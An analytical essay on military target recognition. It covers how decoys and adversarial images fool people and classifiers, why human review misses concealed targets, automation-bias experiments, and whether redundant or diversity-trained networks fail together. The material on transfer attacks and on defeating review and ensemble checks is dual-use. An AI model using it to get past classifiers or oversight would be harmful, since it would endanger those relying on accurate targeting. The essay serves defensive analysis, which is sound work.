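*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) reports that when two texts are printed on top of each other, people can read both but the models read only one. People can separate sharp letters from blurred ones by squinting, stepping back or refocusing. A recent typeface called Decoy Font uses this ability to show one message to machines and another to people.

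Misleading text can also make a model misjudge a picture that it would otherwise judge correctly. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) reports that performance fell by an average of more than 48 per cent after a single round of such text. The paper does not compare models with people, who also believe false captions, so it does not show that models are more easily misled. Newer models are still vulnerable to deliberately altered images. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) describes alterations that transfer to frontier models, though its success rates apply only to the models and settings it tested.

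### Decoys in war

Enemies seldom need an optimised pattern to fool a person. During the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, Yugoslav troops set out dummy tanks and guns, and NATO aircrews, often flying above 15,000 feet (4,600 metres), attacked some of them. When the campaign ended, the Pentagon said aircraft had destroyed about 120 tanks. NATO reduced this to 93 after sending investigators to the sites. Yugoslav commanders admitted to losing 13, and a US Air Force count that became public in 2000 found 14 wrecks.

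Decoys explain only part of that gap. Crews also missed real targets and reported some hits twice, and Yugoslav troops may have removed damaged vehicles before anyone could count them. The figures show how poorly people judged results from the air, but not what share of crews a decoy fooled.

In August 2022, Ukrainian officials said that wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles after Russian drone operators saw the copies and passed on their positions. American officials said Russia was claiming to have destroyed more launchers than the United States had sent. Both countries had an interest in publicising their claimed successes, but the Ukrainian account suggests that the same simple trick fooled trained observers several times. Nobody has published the number of decoys that operators recognised and ignored, so there is no human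 error rate to compare with a model's.

People also misidentify targets when nobody is trying to deceive them. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA, studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan and found that a leading cause was troops mistaking civilians for fighters. He has argued from this work that human control does not by itself protect civilians and that AI could help to prevent some of these deaths. His findings are strong evidence that people make mistakes under pressure, but weaker evidence about deception, because no enemy has designed the error when an observer misreads a farmer's behaviour.

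### The Maven comparison

Only one widely quoted pair of figures compares soldiers with a military system on the same kind of task. The system is Maven, an American programme that uses computer vision to find military equipment in satellite and drone imagery. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of reporting by Bloomberg, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time in tests, compared with 84 per cent for analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's training images came mainly from deserts, and it did worse elsewhere.

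Katrina Manson's Bloomberg story of late February 2024 opens with soldiers at an exercise in the summer of 2020 confirming the Maven system's identification of a decommissioned tank. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces that opening. Manson later wrote a book about the programme, and *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, says that the algorithms struggled with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

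The two percentages are therefore at least two and a half years old, and they measure ordinary accuracy. Nobody is reported to have tried to fool the soldiers or the software in the tests. It is also unclear from the figures how often each reported a target that was not there. Snow and missing turrets are useful examples because an enemy could choose to present either one, and a person who has never seen a tank without its turret will usually still recognise the hull and tracks.

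The programme has grown greatly since then. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, and estimates that it has about 80,000 users. People still check the software's labels. CSIS says that performance has improved dramatically since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, but gives no accuracy figure, and there appears to be no newer public figure than the 60 per cent.

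People who classify each image more accurately than a machine may still find fewer targets, because they can review far fewer images. In 2022, a Maxar executive told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the satellite company's imagery. If analysts with 84 per cent accuracy can look at one image in a hundred, they will find fewer than 1 per cent of the targets, while a system with 60 per cent accuracy that processes every image will find 60 per cent. The Modern War Institute's *MWI Autonomy Papers 2* (2026) likewise says that algorithms can exceed people in the scale of recognition but not necessarily in its accuracy.

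### The person as the weakest part of the system

The most sweeping claim about human weakness comes from *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a 2026 study by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. It compares people with the three things an AI system needs (data, algorithms and computing power) and finds that "the human remains the most vulnerable element of AI".

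The evidence consists of expert interviews, a review of trends, a private workshop and scenario exercises. Nobody measured how often attacks on people succeed compared with attacks on models. The examples are phishing (messages that trick people into giving away access), other forms of manipulation, cognitive bias and the loss of skill as machines take over tasks. An enemy who gets a password from an engineer may be able to steal or corrupt a model without designing a deceptive image. The finding is a good reason to protect the people around a system, but it does not show whether an operator or a classifier is more likely to mistake a dummy tank for a real one.

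### Where people and machines differ

People are most easily fooled by tricks that change the meaning of a scene. A wooden launcher in a plausible position, for example, fits what an observer expects to see. People are also barely better than chance at recognising lies, according to earlier findings noted in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026). Dummies can fool models too, as can patterns that mean nothing to a person. An enemy can't assume that a trick that fools one will also fool the other. In tests of altered images, *SCOOTER* (2025) found little relation between the number of models an image fooled and how easily people noticed the alteration.

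Finding a pattern that fools a model takes a great many trials, which a computer can run easily. Each search by Reznik and colleagues could try up to 11,000 pictures, without access to the networks' weights. Their human participants got through about ten pictures a minute, so the same search on one person would take about 18 hours of continuous work, by which time the person would be tired and might have noticed what was going on. An enemy also needs the model or a good imitation of it.

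An enemy who wants to deceive people, however, can always test his tricks on good stand-ins, since he can show a dummy tank to his own soldiers. People agreed closely in the experiment by Reznik and colleagues, which suggests that what fools his soldiers will often fool the other side's. This is the best argument for thinking that human observers share weaknesses too. It applies more to camouflage and dummies, which an enemy can judge by eye, than to the computer-designed alterations of Gaziv and colleagues.

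People's answers vary with attention, experience and mood, unlike those of identical models, so a trick is less reliable against any one person. But the decoys in Ukraine reportedly worked repeatedly, and an enemy can keep using a decoy until observers learn to recognise it.

Context can help or mislead both people and machines. A person may wonder why a valuable launcher is standing in an open field with no tracks leading to it, but most image classifiers lack the information to detect that anything is odd. Relying on context can also mislead people, either because the enemy has faked the tracks or because people already expect an attack. Vision-language models can use context too, but the results with false text show that an enemy can exploit this.

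People have a clearer advantage in noticing that something is odd. In the experiment by Reznik and colleagues, other people's votes predicted a participant's answer 85 to 87 per cent of the time overall and about 93 per cent of the time when the participant felt certain, so a person's confidence was somewhat informative. The networks that Dujmović and colleagues tested were more than 99 per cent confident about meaningless patterns. Elsayed and colleagues found that people tended to take longer over altered pictures, though the delay was often not statistically significant.

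People may also notice more than they can describe. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, played people distorted recordings that speech software accepted as commands but that listeners in an earlier study could not transcribe. Participants could still tell the recordings from the same sounds played backwards, and could complete common phrases or solve simple sums spoken in them. A listener might therefore suspect that a device had received a command without knowing which one. People have this advantage only when they have the original signal and a reason to examine it, and they may lose it to automation bias when they see only a machine's conclusion.

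An officer can warn observers about a new decoy in one sentence, and the observers can apply the warning to decoys of a different shape. The review of Manson's book says training a single Maven algorithm might take 10,000 labelled images. But once developers have retrained a model, they can copy it to every unit, while each new group of observers needs the warning again and may forget it or become too suspicious of real targets.

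A capable enemy can deceive both people and machine classifiers, but the two are not equally easy to deceive in every way. It is plausible that dummies and camouflage fool them equally easily, but nobody has measured the two side by side under the same deception. Patterns optimised against a particular model barely affect a person with time to look in most experiments, and an enemy can find such patterns by automated search and reuse them against every copy of the model. A person watching the original scene is therefore a useful second observer against these patterns, but may make the same mistake as the machine when looking at a convincing wooden dummy of a launcher.

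## Whether human review catches errors an enemy has induced

A person watching the original scene can see through many patterns that fool a classifier, but reviewers usually see only the images the classifier selected, with its label attached. Whether they catch a deception depends on which images reach them and how much the label influences their judgement.

### From the sensor to the decision

Suppose a drone films a road. Software may discard frames that look empty before anyone stores them. A classifier scores the remaining frames, flags those that score above a threshold the operator has set, and drops the rest. A reviewer approves or rejects each flagged frame. A commander then decides whether to attack, often from a written summary or a symbol on a map.

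As in RAND's scenario, the reviewer may recognise a decoy that the classifier has flagged, but never sees a hidden tank that the classifier has given a low score. A commander who doubts a report can ask to see the frame it was based on, but has no reason to ask about a tank that nobody reported.

Psychologists who study automation distinguish between errors of commission, in which a person acts on a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Decoys lead to errors of commission, and concealment leads to errors of omission.

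Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) argue in *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems* that fooling the model is not enough for an attack to succeed, because a person can still reject the wrong output. This is true of decoys, but an attacker who hides a tank from the classifier has usually succeeded already, because there is no detection for a person to review.

### What a reviewer can recover

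Suppose there are 100 real targets in an area and the classifier normally flags 90 of them. The enemy conceals its vehicles, and the classifier flags only 30. A perfect reviewer approves all 30 but can do nothing about the other 70. The enemy also sets out decoys, and the classifier flags 300 of them. A reviewer who rejects 80 per cent of these decoys still approves 60.

| What the enemy does | Real targets approved | False targets approved | Share of approved targets that are real |
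|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 0 | 100% |
| Conceals vehicles | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| Sets out decoys | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| Both | 30 | 60 | 33% |

More generally, if there are N real targets, the classifier flags a share s of them, and the reviewer approves a share a of those, the force ends up with:

real targets approved = N × s × a

Since a is at most 1, the result is at most N × s, however good the reviewer is. Better training raises a, but concealment lowers s.

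When the enemy only conceals its vehicles, every target the reviewer approves is still real. The reviewer's record therefore looks as good as before, although the force now misses two-thirds of the vehicles it used to find. A drop in flags might alert someone, but it could also mean that the enemy has moved away.

Decoys also take up the reviewer's time. At a minute per image, a reviewer needs an hour and a half for 90 flags and five and a half hours for 330. If only the original hour and a half is available, each image gets about 16 seconds. A reviewer who rejects 80 per cent of decoys when given a minute per image may reject fewer in 16 seconds. If the rate falls to 60 per cent, the number of false targets doubles to 120. Lowering the classifier's threshold would detect some of the hidden vehicles but also send the reviewer more false alarms.

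### Experiments on automation bias

A rejection rate of 80 per cent is only an assumption, even for images that reach the reviewer. Automation bias could make it much lower. The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both with 9,000 adults in the United States, Australia, France, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, China and Russia, though the Chinese and Russian samples covered only city dwellers. Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds for each of ten aircraft, with some features partly or fully obscured. They gave an answer, received advice from what they were told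 was a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right.

People with the least background in AI were slightly more likely to distrust its advice. Those with a little background were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those with the most background. The pattern resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their understanding. But only 25 of the 9,000 people answered the survey's questions about AI correctly, so the study provides little evidence about experts.

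Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Their paper, *What is Human in Judgment?*, compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the survey group 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age and trust in AI. These figures come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

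The true rates are probably higher. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and AI gave the advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 rounds with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues analysed 516, so they seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to switch to. Wrong advice can mislead only people whose first answer was right, and in the practice rounds the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent. If their first answers in the test were right as often as in practice, wrong advice made the cadets give up a right answer about 11 per cent of the time and the public about 35 per cent.

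The same problem affects the finding on algorithm aversion. According to the paper, both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but that figure seems to include rounds in which people were already right and had no reason to change their answer.

The cadets changed their answer 8.5 per cent of the time when they believed that the analyst or AI had been extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when they believed that testing was still under way. The researchers conclude from this that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. But the advice was right or wrong at random in both cases, so the stated level of testing was no guide to whether it was right. A reviewer in war runs a similar risk if a classifier's good record on ordinary images leads him to trust it on images that an enemy has designed.

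A better classifier may make its reviewers worse at catching errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

The setting probably made the participants look better in one respect, because they committed to an answer before they saw the advice. A reviewer who opens an image with a box already drawn around a "tank" has no earlier opinion to defend. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because everyone saw every aircraft, so it provides no evidence about concealment, where review helps least.

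### Reviewers facing manipulated output

Chance determined the errors in these experiments, but an enemy would choose errors that a reviewer is likely to accept. Very few researchers have tested reviewers against such errors. Fan and colleagues searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025, kept by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, and found nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors, none of them from 2025. They narrowed the list with software before reading the remaining papers, so they may have missed some, but even ten times as many would be under 1 per cent of the list.

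They also found that most studies that do include people test them separately from the model. Elsayed and colleagues, for example, showed altered photographs to people who had not seen any network's answer. This tests whether an image fools both people and networks, but not whether a person who would have been right alone accepts a machine's wrong answer.

Medicine provides some closer evidence. In one experiment, accurate AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses modestly more accurate, while advice from a biased model reduced accuracy by about three times as much. Even with explanations of the biased model's reasoning, accuracy stayed 9.1 percentage points below the level without AI. In a separate test with electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity, a manipulated tool reduced the accuracy of doctors in specialist training from 57 to 48 per cent. Reading a heart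 trace is very different from finding a tank, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the participants were trained people working in their own field, so the results make it hard to assume that expertise alone protects a reviewer.

Fan and colleagues write that such attacks are limited because people quickly lose trust in a system after a few conspicuous errors, and once they stop using it, the attacker can no longer mislead them through it. But an enemy who can cause obvious errors may persuade a unit to switch off a classifier that is right most of the time, which would help him nearly as much. People also relax their checks after a run of correct answers, so they may then miss a serious error.

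### Patriot, Aegis and the Vincennes

The best-documented wartime failures of human review come from air defence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the US Army's Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's ship-defence system. Both can select and engage targets automatically under defined conditions.

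People were nominally in control during both Patriot shootdowns of 2003. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Breaking Defense points out that the second shootdown came after the Army had introduced new measures to put people firmly in control.

The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the crew that shot it down had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms. A person approved the shot, but an operator with so little time and such training has little basis for deciding that the machine is wrong.

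CSET concludes from the comparison that organisations can use the same technology differently, and that their doctrine, training and certification can build in automation bias. Efforts to reduce the bias can succeed, though mishaps remain possible. In the report's aviation cases, a confusing interface contributed to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. A rule requiring human approval does not address doctrine, training, certification or interface design.

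The best-known case of the opposite error involves Aegis. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues slightly oversimplify when they treat this as algorithm aversion because, they say, Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while members of the crew reported a descending fighter. The system held information that could have corrected them, but someone still had to read it properly during a fight with Iranian gunboats.

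Deferring less to the machine might have saved the Tornado, while deferring more might have saved the airliner. In both cases the people responsible needed to compare the machine's output with other evidence in very little time. No enemy had designed either error, so review can fail even without deception, and it is hard to expect review to do better when an enemy is choosing the inputs.

### The Chinese ship that American forces nearly boarded

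In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) were the first to report a more recent case, for CNN on 18 September 2026. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated across the US military falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* summarises the events that CNN's sources described. An analyst at a special operations command used a chatbot to examine information about a ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public material with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which officials treated like any other. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials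 looked more closely, learned that AI had helped produce the report, and found the error. They called off the operation.

The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. Readers may view a chatbot's answer with some suspicion, but a report in the usual format looks as though an analyst has already weighed the evidence. Several people were in the loop, but those who read only the finished report missed the error. The officials who caught it had gone back to the underlying material.

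None of these accounts mentions deception by China or anyone else. The chatbot appears to have made an ordinary mistake, so the case is not an example of adversarial brittleness. But it suggests that an enemy might mislead a chatbot by planting a false document in the public material it draws on.

The evidence is also thinner than the number of headlines suggests, because the later stories all rely on CNN, which relied on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment, and CNN could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government system. The accounts differ on who made the mistake. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes it to the analyst, while TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* attributes it to the chatbot.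 TechRadar also notes that nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through or whether the analyst knew of the error.

Advocates of human control can say that people stopped the operation in time, while critics can reply that this took luck, since the check came only shortly before the boarding. Both readings fit what CNN reported. One of its sources said the military has no real guidance on how a human in the loop will prevent civilian casualties or friendly fire.

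### What makes review work

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from an American advocacy group, argues that brittleness is a problem for designers rather than operators, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. The clearest example is access to raw data, because no later training or order can restore frames the sensor has discarded.

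Reviewers need that raw data and should form a view of it before they see the machine's label. The officials who stopped the boarding had to examine the information behind the finished report. In the experiment, the cadets were asked for a first answer before they received advice, and an armed force could copy this by hiding the label until the reviewer has entered a judgement. This would slow the work, so a unit might do it only for a random share of images or for the most consequential decisions.

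People under tight deadlines tend to follow the machine, as Fan and colleagues conclude from earlier research. A force that plans for 90 flags a day should expect an enemy to trigger 330. It needs a rule for handling the excess, such as calling in more reviewers or letting some images wait. Without one, reviewers will probably approve faster.

Reviewers also need the authority to refuse without having to prove that the machine is wrong. The Army found that Patriot crews trusted their system without question, and a crew like that is unlikely to use its formal power to refuse. This authority is a limited safeguard, because reviewers can also overrule a machine that is right, as the Vincennes case shows.

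None of these measures helps find targets that the classifier has missed, so someone also has to look at material it did not flag. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images each contain one of the targets from the earlier example, ignoring the decoys, and that a reviewer checks 500 randomly chosen unflagged images a day. Normally the classifier misses 10 targets, and the daily sample will contain one about every second day. After the enemy conceals targets, the classifier misses 70, and the daily sample will contain 3.5 on average.

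Those three or four targets are only 5 per cent of what the classifier missed, so sampling is a poor way of recovering targets, but it works much better as an alarm. If the unit investigates whenever a sample contains three or more missed targets, it will have a false alarm on about 1 per cent of normal days and will catch the concealment on about 69 per cent of the days when the enemy uses it. With fresh images each day, the chance of catching it within two days is about 90 per cent. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every target in the sample. A reviewer would probably recognise a vehicle that an adversarial patch hides from the classifier, but might miss one under a good camouflage net.

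Reviewers who hardly ever see an error stop expecting one, and planting errors is a way to keep them alert. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Testers can also use planted errors to measure how well reviewers perform. If reviewers reject 40 of 50 planted decoys, the best estimate of their rejection rate is 80 per cent, but with so small a test the true rate could easily lie between 67 and 89 per cent. At those rates, reviewers shown 300 decoys would approve between about 34 and 99 of them as targets. Testers can plant only the decoys they have thought of, so reviewers may do worse against the enemy's own.

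### The reply that an enemy must fool two judges

Defenders of human review can argue that it is worthwhile even though reviewers make many mistakes. A trick that fools the classifier may not fool a person, so the enemy has to find one that fools both. In the decoy example, the reviewer was wrong about one decoy in five and still reduced the number of false targets from 300 to 60.

The same arrangement has the opposite effect for hidden targets. A target counts only if the classifier flags it and the reviewer approves it, so the enemy needs to fool only one of them. If the classifier finds 30 per cent of the hidden targets, a reviewer looking at the same images would recognise 70 per cent, and their errors are independent, then the two together would find 21 per cent.

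| Arrangement | Real targets reported, of 100 | Decoys reported, of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 30 | 300 |
| Reviewer checks what the classifier flags | 21 | 60 |
| Both search all the images, and either can report | 79 | 300 |

The last arrangement is the only one in which the enemy has to fool both judges to hide a tank, but it requires a person to search everything and lets every decoy through. A force that fears attacking the wrong things more than missing the right ones will prefer the second arrangement, but should not expect it to protect against concealment as well.

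To catch these errors, the reviewer and the classifier must also be fooled by different things. Most computer-designed patterns do not fool both, but a wooden launcher in a plausible position may. The reviewer must judge the image rather than rely on the classifier's label. If automation bias leads reviewers to accept half of the decoys, 150 false targets get through instead of 60. Where jamming has cut the operator's link, no human can review the classifier's decision.

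The protection that human review gives depends on the enemy's aim. If the enemy wants the force to waste its missiles, a reviewer who rejects 80 per cent of decoys saves four out of every five missiles that would have been fired at them. But an enemy who wants to induce a single disastrous strike, such as one on a hospital, can keep trying. If the reviewer has a one in five chance of approving each attempt, and the judgements are independent, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one of 15 attempts will be approved.

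## Whether redundant systems of different design fail separately

A force without enough people to review every image can have several machines check one another. The permissive argument holds only if these machines seldom fail on the same input. Software engineers tested a similar assumption on ordinary programs in the 1980s, and their results help explain what happens when an enemy looks for inputs that defeat several neural networks at once.

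### How a vote reduces errors

In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from one specification. The programs run in parallel on the same input, and another program, the voter, compares their outputs and passes on the majority answer. The method works only if the teams make different mistakes.

Suppose that three versions each fail with probability p, and that their failures are independent. The vote fails if exactly two versions fail, which has probability 3p²(1−p), or if all three fail, which has probability p³. Adding these gives:

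probability that the vote fails = 3p² − 2p³

If three versions each fail 10 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, a majority vote among them fails 2.8 per cent of the time. Voting reduces failures by a much larger factor when the versions are more reliable. If each fails once in 1,000 cases, the vote fails about three times in a million. But if all three always fail on the same inputs, the vote fails as often as a single version would.

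### Why separate teams produce related failures

Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that teams can work entirely separately and still write programs that fail together. Let θ(x) be the probability that a version fails on input x, averaged over all the versions that a team might write. The average of θ across inputs is p, the overall failure rate. Two separately written versions both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so across all inputs:

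probability that both fail = p² + Var(θ)

The variance of θ, Var(θ), is zero only if every input is equally hard. If some inputs are harder than others, the versions fail together more often than p², the rate expected if they failed independently.

For example, suppose that every version handles the same 80 per cent of inputs correctly, but that half of all versions fail on each of the other 20 per cent. The overall failure rate is still 10 per cent, but two versions now fail together on 5 per cent of inputs instead of 1 per cent. A majority vote of three also fails on 10 per cent of inputs, so it is no better than a single version. On an input where more than half of all possible versions fail, a vote is more likely to fail than one version chosen at random, and adding more versions makes failure more likely.

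These averages apply only when inputs arrive at random. Against an enemy, the relevant value of θ is the one at the hardest input he can find and stage. In the example, an enemy who presented only the hard inputs would defeat the vote half the time.

A later model by Littlewood and Miller is more hopeful. If teams A and B use different methods, different inputs may be hard for each of them. Two versions then fail together with probability:

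p_A · p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. With a negative covariance, the versions fail together less often than if their failures were independent. In *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023) use this model to correct what they call the common mistake of treating independent development as design diversity, when teams kept apart may still choose similar designs.

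### Twenty-seven programs for one missile decision

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, based on a problem from an aerospace company. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes, check them against 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. They wrote 27 programs, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine.

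Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests before it entered the experiment, so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million. They counted a failure if a program crashed or if any of its 241 results, most of them intermediate, differed from the reference.

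The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. Exactly two programs failed together on 551 tests, three on 343, four on 242, and between five and eight on the other 119. The total was about 100 standard deviations above the expected number, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

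Programs written at different universities still shared failures. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed all of those tests too. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. In one case, programmers had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle between them. Some allowed for an angle of 0 degrees but not 180, or the reverse. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The specification was clear on this point, so a clearer one would not have helped.

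Voting still made failures much less common. A single program failed about 700 times in a million on average, while a majority vote of three programs failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once in a million. A designer who assumed independence would therefore have expected voting to cut failures by a factor of more than 600, but it cut them by a factor of less than 20.

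The test inputs were random, not chosen to defeat the programs. Even so, two of the million inputs each made eight of the 27 programs fail.

### The dispute over the experiment

Advocates of N-version programming, mostly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, argued that the experiment's student programmers had worked too casually, that 200 tests were too few and that the problem was too small to allow real variety. They also reported that identical faults were rare in their own six-program study.

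Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the 200 tests were only an entry check, run after the students' own testing. Votes of three programs failed far less often in their experiment than in the two UCLA experiments that had published a figure, though one of those may have used deliberately difficult inputs. Counting identical faults was also the wrong measure, because unrelated faults in different parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. Programs that share a fault may also rarely fail together. Four of the 27 programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, but this fault made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times.

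The strongest part of the reply is a replication by a group led by David Eckhardt of NASA. The group collected the same kind of data on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The average failure rate was 0.006 for one program and 0.0002 for a vote of three. Redundancy therefore cut the failure rate thirtyfold on random inputs, even though the failures were related.

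Knight and Leveson claimed only that programs did not fail independently on the problem they had set, and that designers should not rely on calculations that assume independence. Their programs were short, and students wrote them. They also pointed out that hardly anyone had compared N-version programming with spending the same money on better testing. Shimeall and Leveson did make that comparison, and found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind shared failures. This makes sense if test designers overlook the same cases as programmers.

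### How attacks pass from one network to another

Neural networks trained on similar examples can also have similar weaknesses. In a RAND study of how much an attacker gains from knowing the target, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to sort tiny photographs from the public CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes, such as cars, dogs and ships. It was right 73 per cent of the time. They then attacked it repeatedly with the fast gradient sign method, giving the attacker less information each time.

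| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The network itself (white-box) | 8% |
| The training images and the network's design | 10% |
| The training images only | 16% |
| The network's design only | 15% |
| Neither (black-box) | 18% |

Random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. An attacker who had never seen the network or its training images could therefore use a stand-in to do most of the damage that an attacker with access to both could do. If a force had used that stand-in as its backup, an attack on the backup would usually have defeated the main network as well.

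This test probably overstates how well attacks transfer in war. The attacker's training images came from the same collection as the defender's, and even when he guessed the defender's design wrongly, he used a smaller network of the same type. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the attacker's training images to make the two sets less alike, the defender's accuracy rose from 18 to 20 per cent. The attacker could also alter every pixel, which an enemy using paint cannot do.

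Zhang and colleagues also tested a defence that they call shelved models. The defender divides the training images into several parts, trains a network on each, uses one and keeps the others in reserve. If an enemy steals the network in use, the defender replaces it with a spare that the enemy has not seen. But each network learns from fewer images. Under the black-box attack, a network trained on all the images was right 18 per cent of the time, while three networks trained on a third each were right only 10 to 12 per cent of the time. This was slightly better than a stolen network, which was right 8 per cent of the time, so they recommend shelving only if theft is likely. The spares were also trained on images from the same collection and had the same kind of design, so there is little reason to expect them to fail on different inputs.

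*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual explanation for transfer. Photographs contain faint patterns that mean nothing to people but help predict the label, so networks learn them. Separately trained networks tend to learn the same patterns, and an attacker who changes a pattern can therefore mislead many networks.

Making a network process images in an unusual way can break this connection. Zhang and colleagues shuffled the pixels before the network processed them, in a way the attacker could not easily copy, and the attacks became much less effective. The shuffling also destroyed some of the local detail that such networks use, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 20 per cent.

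Rosales and colleagues found a similar drawback without any attacker. They tested all 364 possible groups of three from 14 networks, which included several quite different designs. On ordinary test photographs, most groups were less accurate by majority vote than their best member alone. Averaging the networks' scores worked better than voting, because in a vote two weak networks can outvote a good one.

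A majority vote among several networks can be less accurate than the best network alone, even if their errors are independent. If one network is wrong 5 per cent of the time and two others are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, the majority vote is wrong 5.6 per cent of the time. A force that adds poor models for variety may end up with a worse detector than it started with.

### Training networks to disagree

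Instead of hoping that networks will differ, a developer can train a group of them, an ensemble, to have different weaknesses. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, do this with the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change an image so that a network's error rises fastest. If two networks have gradients g₁ and g₂, their similarity is:

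(g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|)

The result is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. During training, the developer penalizes similar gradients as well as wrong answers, to make a change that harms one network less likely to harm the others.

Kariyappa and Qureshi trained ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them without using their weights. For one network design, diversity training raised an ensemble's accuracy under the most effective of five attacks from 8.8 to 35 per cent, and under another attack from 9.5 to 51.4 per cent. But the 51.4 per cent fell to 5.6 per cent when the attacker could change each pixel three times as much. Diversity training also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 85.1 to 82.4 per cent.

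Simple geometry suggests why a larger alteration can fool most of the networks. Suppose that three networks have gradients of equal length, at right angles to one another. If the attacker alters the image in the direction halfway between two of the gradients, the error of each of those two networks rises about 71 per cent as fast as it would under an attack on that network alone. The attacker can therefore defeat two of the three networks with an alteration only about 1.4 times as large as the one needed to defeat a single network.

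The best arrangement for the defender puts the three networks' gradients in one plane, 120 degrees apart. Even then, an attacker can raise the error of any two networks at once, though only half as fast as he could raise the error of one alone, so he needs an alteration about twice as large. This is a first approximation, because gradients change as the image changes, but it suggests that disagreement among the gradients makes an attack harder without preventing it.

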